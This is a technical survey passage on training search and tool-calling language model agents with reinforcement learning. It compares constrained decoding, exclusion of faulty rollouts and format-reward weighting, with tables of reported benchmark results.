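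A program that blocks disallowed tokens guarantees that the tags appear in an allowed order, but the model can still write a useless query or run out of tokens before it answers. *JevSpawn* (2026) notes that blocking tokens one at a time also distorts the model's probabilities. The program checks only whether each token is allowed, not whether the model is likely to continue well after it.

According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), constraining the final answer generally helps if the reasoning before it stays the same, because it moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. Constraining the reasoning helps only if the rules still allow suitable reasoning. Developers of search agents would therefore do better to constrain the tags and calls than the thinking between them.

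The rules can also remove a response that the model needs. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tool names may leave the model no way to decline to call a tool. Even adding a "none" option may not be enough. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) included one, and constrained decoding raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at selecting tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. But it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of recognising that no tool fits, from 83.6% to 60.9%. Rules for a search agent should therefore allow it to answer "I don't know" or refuse.

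When constrained decoding allows only one token, the model hasn't chosen it, so the reinforcement learning update should skip that token, as it skips retrieved text. The model then isn't trained to produce the token on its own, so the constraint has to stay in place after training.

### Leaving faulty rollouts out of the update

The training algorithm can ignore a faulty rollout instead of penalizing it. Xue and colleagues do this for any rollout with a "void turn", in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical cases are unfinished code, repeated text and responses that stop too early. The algorithm masks every token in the rollout, including those from the good turns.

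SimpleTIR traces the instability of multi-turn training to tokens that the model wrote with very low probability, often after unfamiliar tool output. These tokens can produce extremely large updates, because even a small increase in a tiny probability makes the ratio of new to old probability very large, and clipping doesn't cap this ratio from above when the advantage is negative. Void turns, which contain neither a complete code block nor a final answer, are a sign of such text and are rare in successful rollouts.

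| Treatment, 7-billion-parameter base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Stop at a void turn, but keep the rollout in the update | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Mask only the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask only the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Leave out rollouts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

*Best scores within 1,000 training steps.*

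The second row is the closest to a penalty, because a rollout that stops without an answer normally gets a negative advantage. Leaving such rollouts out worked much better, but whether a run collapses can depend on chance. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), one of two runs with identical settings collapsed after about step 78 while the other stayed stable. Both runs gave extra weight to failed rollouts. Xue and colleagues caution that void turns may not be a useful signal in other tasks.

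The Tongyi developers similarly exclude some failed rollouts when training for search, such as those that reach the length limit without an answer. In preliminary experiments, training on all failed rollouts was less stable and could end in what they call policy collapse. They give no figures for the effect.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) masks rollouts that run out of tokens or turns, but still counts their scores in the group average. It treats malformed calls more strictly, because a 4-billion-parameter model began producing large numbers of them after about 40 steps. An invalid JSON call now ends the rollout and counts as a format violation. *LexiHorizon* (2026), another search agent, also penalises malformed rollouts.

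#### How the update differs from a penalty

Let v be the share of rollouts that are valid and q the share of valid rollouts that are correct, and assume that invalid rollouts are never correct. The average score is vq if an invalid rollout scores 0, and vq − c(1 − v) if it scores −c. Under all the methods, the average score rises with q at the same rate, v, but the rate at which it rises with v differs between methods.

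| Treatment of invalid rollouts | Push towards valid format | With v = 0.8 and q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of c | q + c | 1.4 (c = 1) |
| Score of zero | q | 0.4 |
| Left out of the update, but counted as zero in the average | q(1 − v) | 0.08 |
| Left out of both | 0 | 0 |

*For large groups, without division by the standard deviation.*

The last two rows follow from the average advantage of the valid rollouts, which is q minus the group average. Counting the invalid rollouts as zeros makes the group average vq, which leaves a small positive advantage. Excluding them makes the group average q, so the average advantage is zero.

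Excluding a faulty rollout from the update therefore protects its good steps but teaches the model little or nothing about format. A model could finish fewer and fewer rollouts, and the update would not correct this as long as the finished ones were accurate. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) tests a compromise that excludes all of a failed rollout except the tokens where the model was least certain.

### Lowering the format weight

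A format reward has almost no effect once nearly all rollouts are valid, because a bonus that every rollout in a group receives leaves the advantages unchanged. If 99% of rollouts are valid, then in about 95% of groups of five, all the rollouts are valid.

In the remaining 5% of rollouts, the format reward can still have a strong effect, since GRPO may penalise one missing tag as much as a wrong answer. Removing the reward would avoid penalising the good searches in those rollouts, but it would also remove the main protection against a gradual loss of format like the one Sun and Kazakov observed.

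*ToolRL* tested two ways of shifting weight from format to correctness. In one, the correctness reward was set to a third of its normal scale for the first 30 steps and then returned to full scale, at which point the format reward was halved. In the other, both rewards started at the same scale and the weight shifted gradually.

| Overall tool-calling accuracy | Constant weights | Equal weights | Sudden shift | Gradual shift |
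|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 46.20 | 39.47 | 38.85 | 45.71 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 52.98 | 51.76 | 50.66 | 53.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.10 | 42.47 | 41.33 | 46.85 |

*The constant weights favour correctness three to one.*

*ToolRL* concludes that abrupt changes to the reward weights harm training and gradual ones help. The gradual shift beat constant weights on two of three models. The sudden shift did about as badly as keeping the weights equal throughout, so the abruptness may not have caused the harm. The format weight did not reach zero in either schedule.

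Other experiments left out the format reward from the beginning:

- *SSRL* (2025) trains a model to write its own search results from memory. Without a format reward, base and instruct models both scored lower, and their responses grew much longer.
- *TPRU* (2026) trains a model on images. Without a format reward, it scored lower on all five reported measures, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points.
- *FrameThinker* (2025) trains an agent to examine long videos. With a large format reward, the agent learned to guess immediately, because every action risked a format error. The developers dropped the reward and relied on the fact that an invalid action ends the rollout.

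None of these experiments shows what happens when a model loses the reward after it has mastered the format. To test this, researchers could train a search agent until about 99% of its rollouts are valid, then continue from that checkpoint with the format reward kept, faded out or removed.

### Which method suits which model

A base model that rarely writes a working search call needs something to push it towards the format, such as Jin and colleagues' format reward or R1-Searcher's first stage. Exclusion alone is risky for such a model, although it worked for Xue and colleagues' base models, which probably knew Python from pretraining. Xue and colleagues also left out the chat template, whose special tokens a base model hasn't learned to use.

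Some models, such as the smaller DeepSeek reasoning model in Jin and colleagues' study, can follow the layout but tend to answer from memory instead of searching. R1-Searcher's reward for searching targets this problem directly. The closest evidence that this reward would help is the Llama model that stopped searching without Stage 1.

For an instruct model that already writes native tool calls, the simplest choice is to keep that format and reward the final answer. *ToolRL*'s results are a reason not to fine-tune such a model on a few hundred examples first. If a small model starts producing broken JSON, the developer can constrain the calls or penalise the errors, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does.

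A model fine-tuned on many complete, successful rollouts probably doesn't need a format reward, as in Tongyi DeepResearch, and its developer can leave truncated rollouts out of the update. Neither choice does much to maintain the format, so the developer should track the share of valid rollouts and, if that share starts to fall, strengthen the KL penalty or add a small format penalty.
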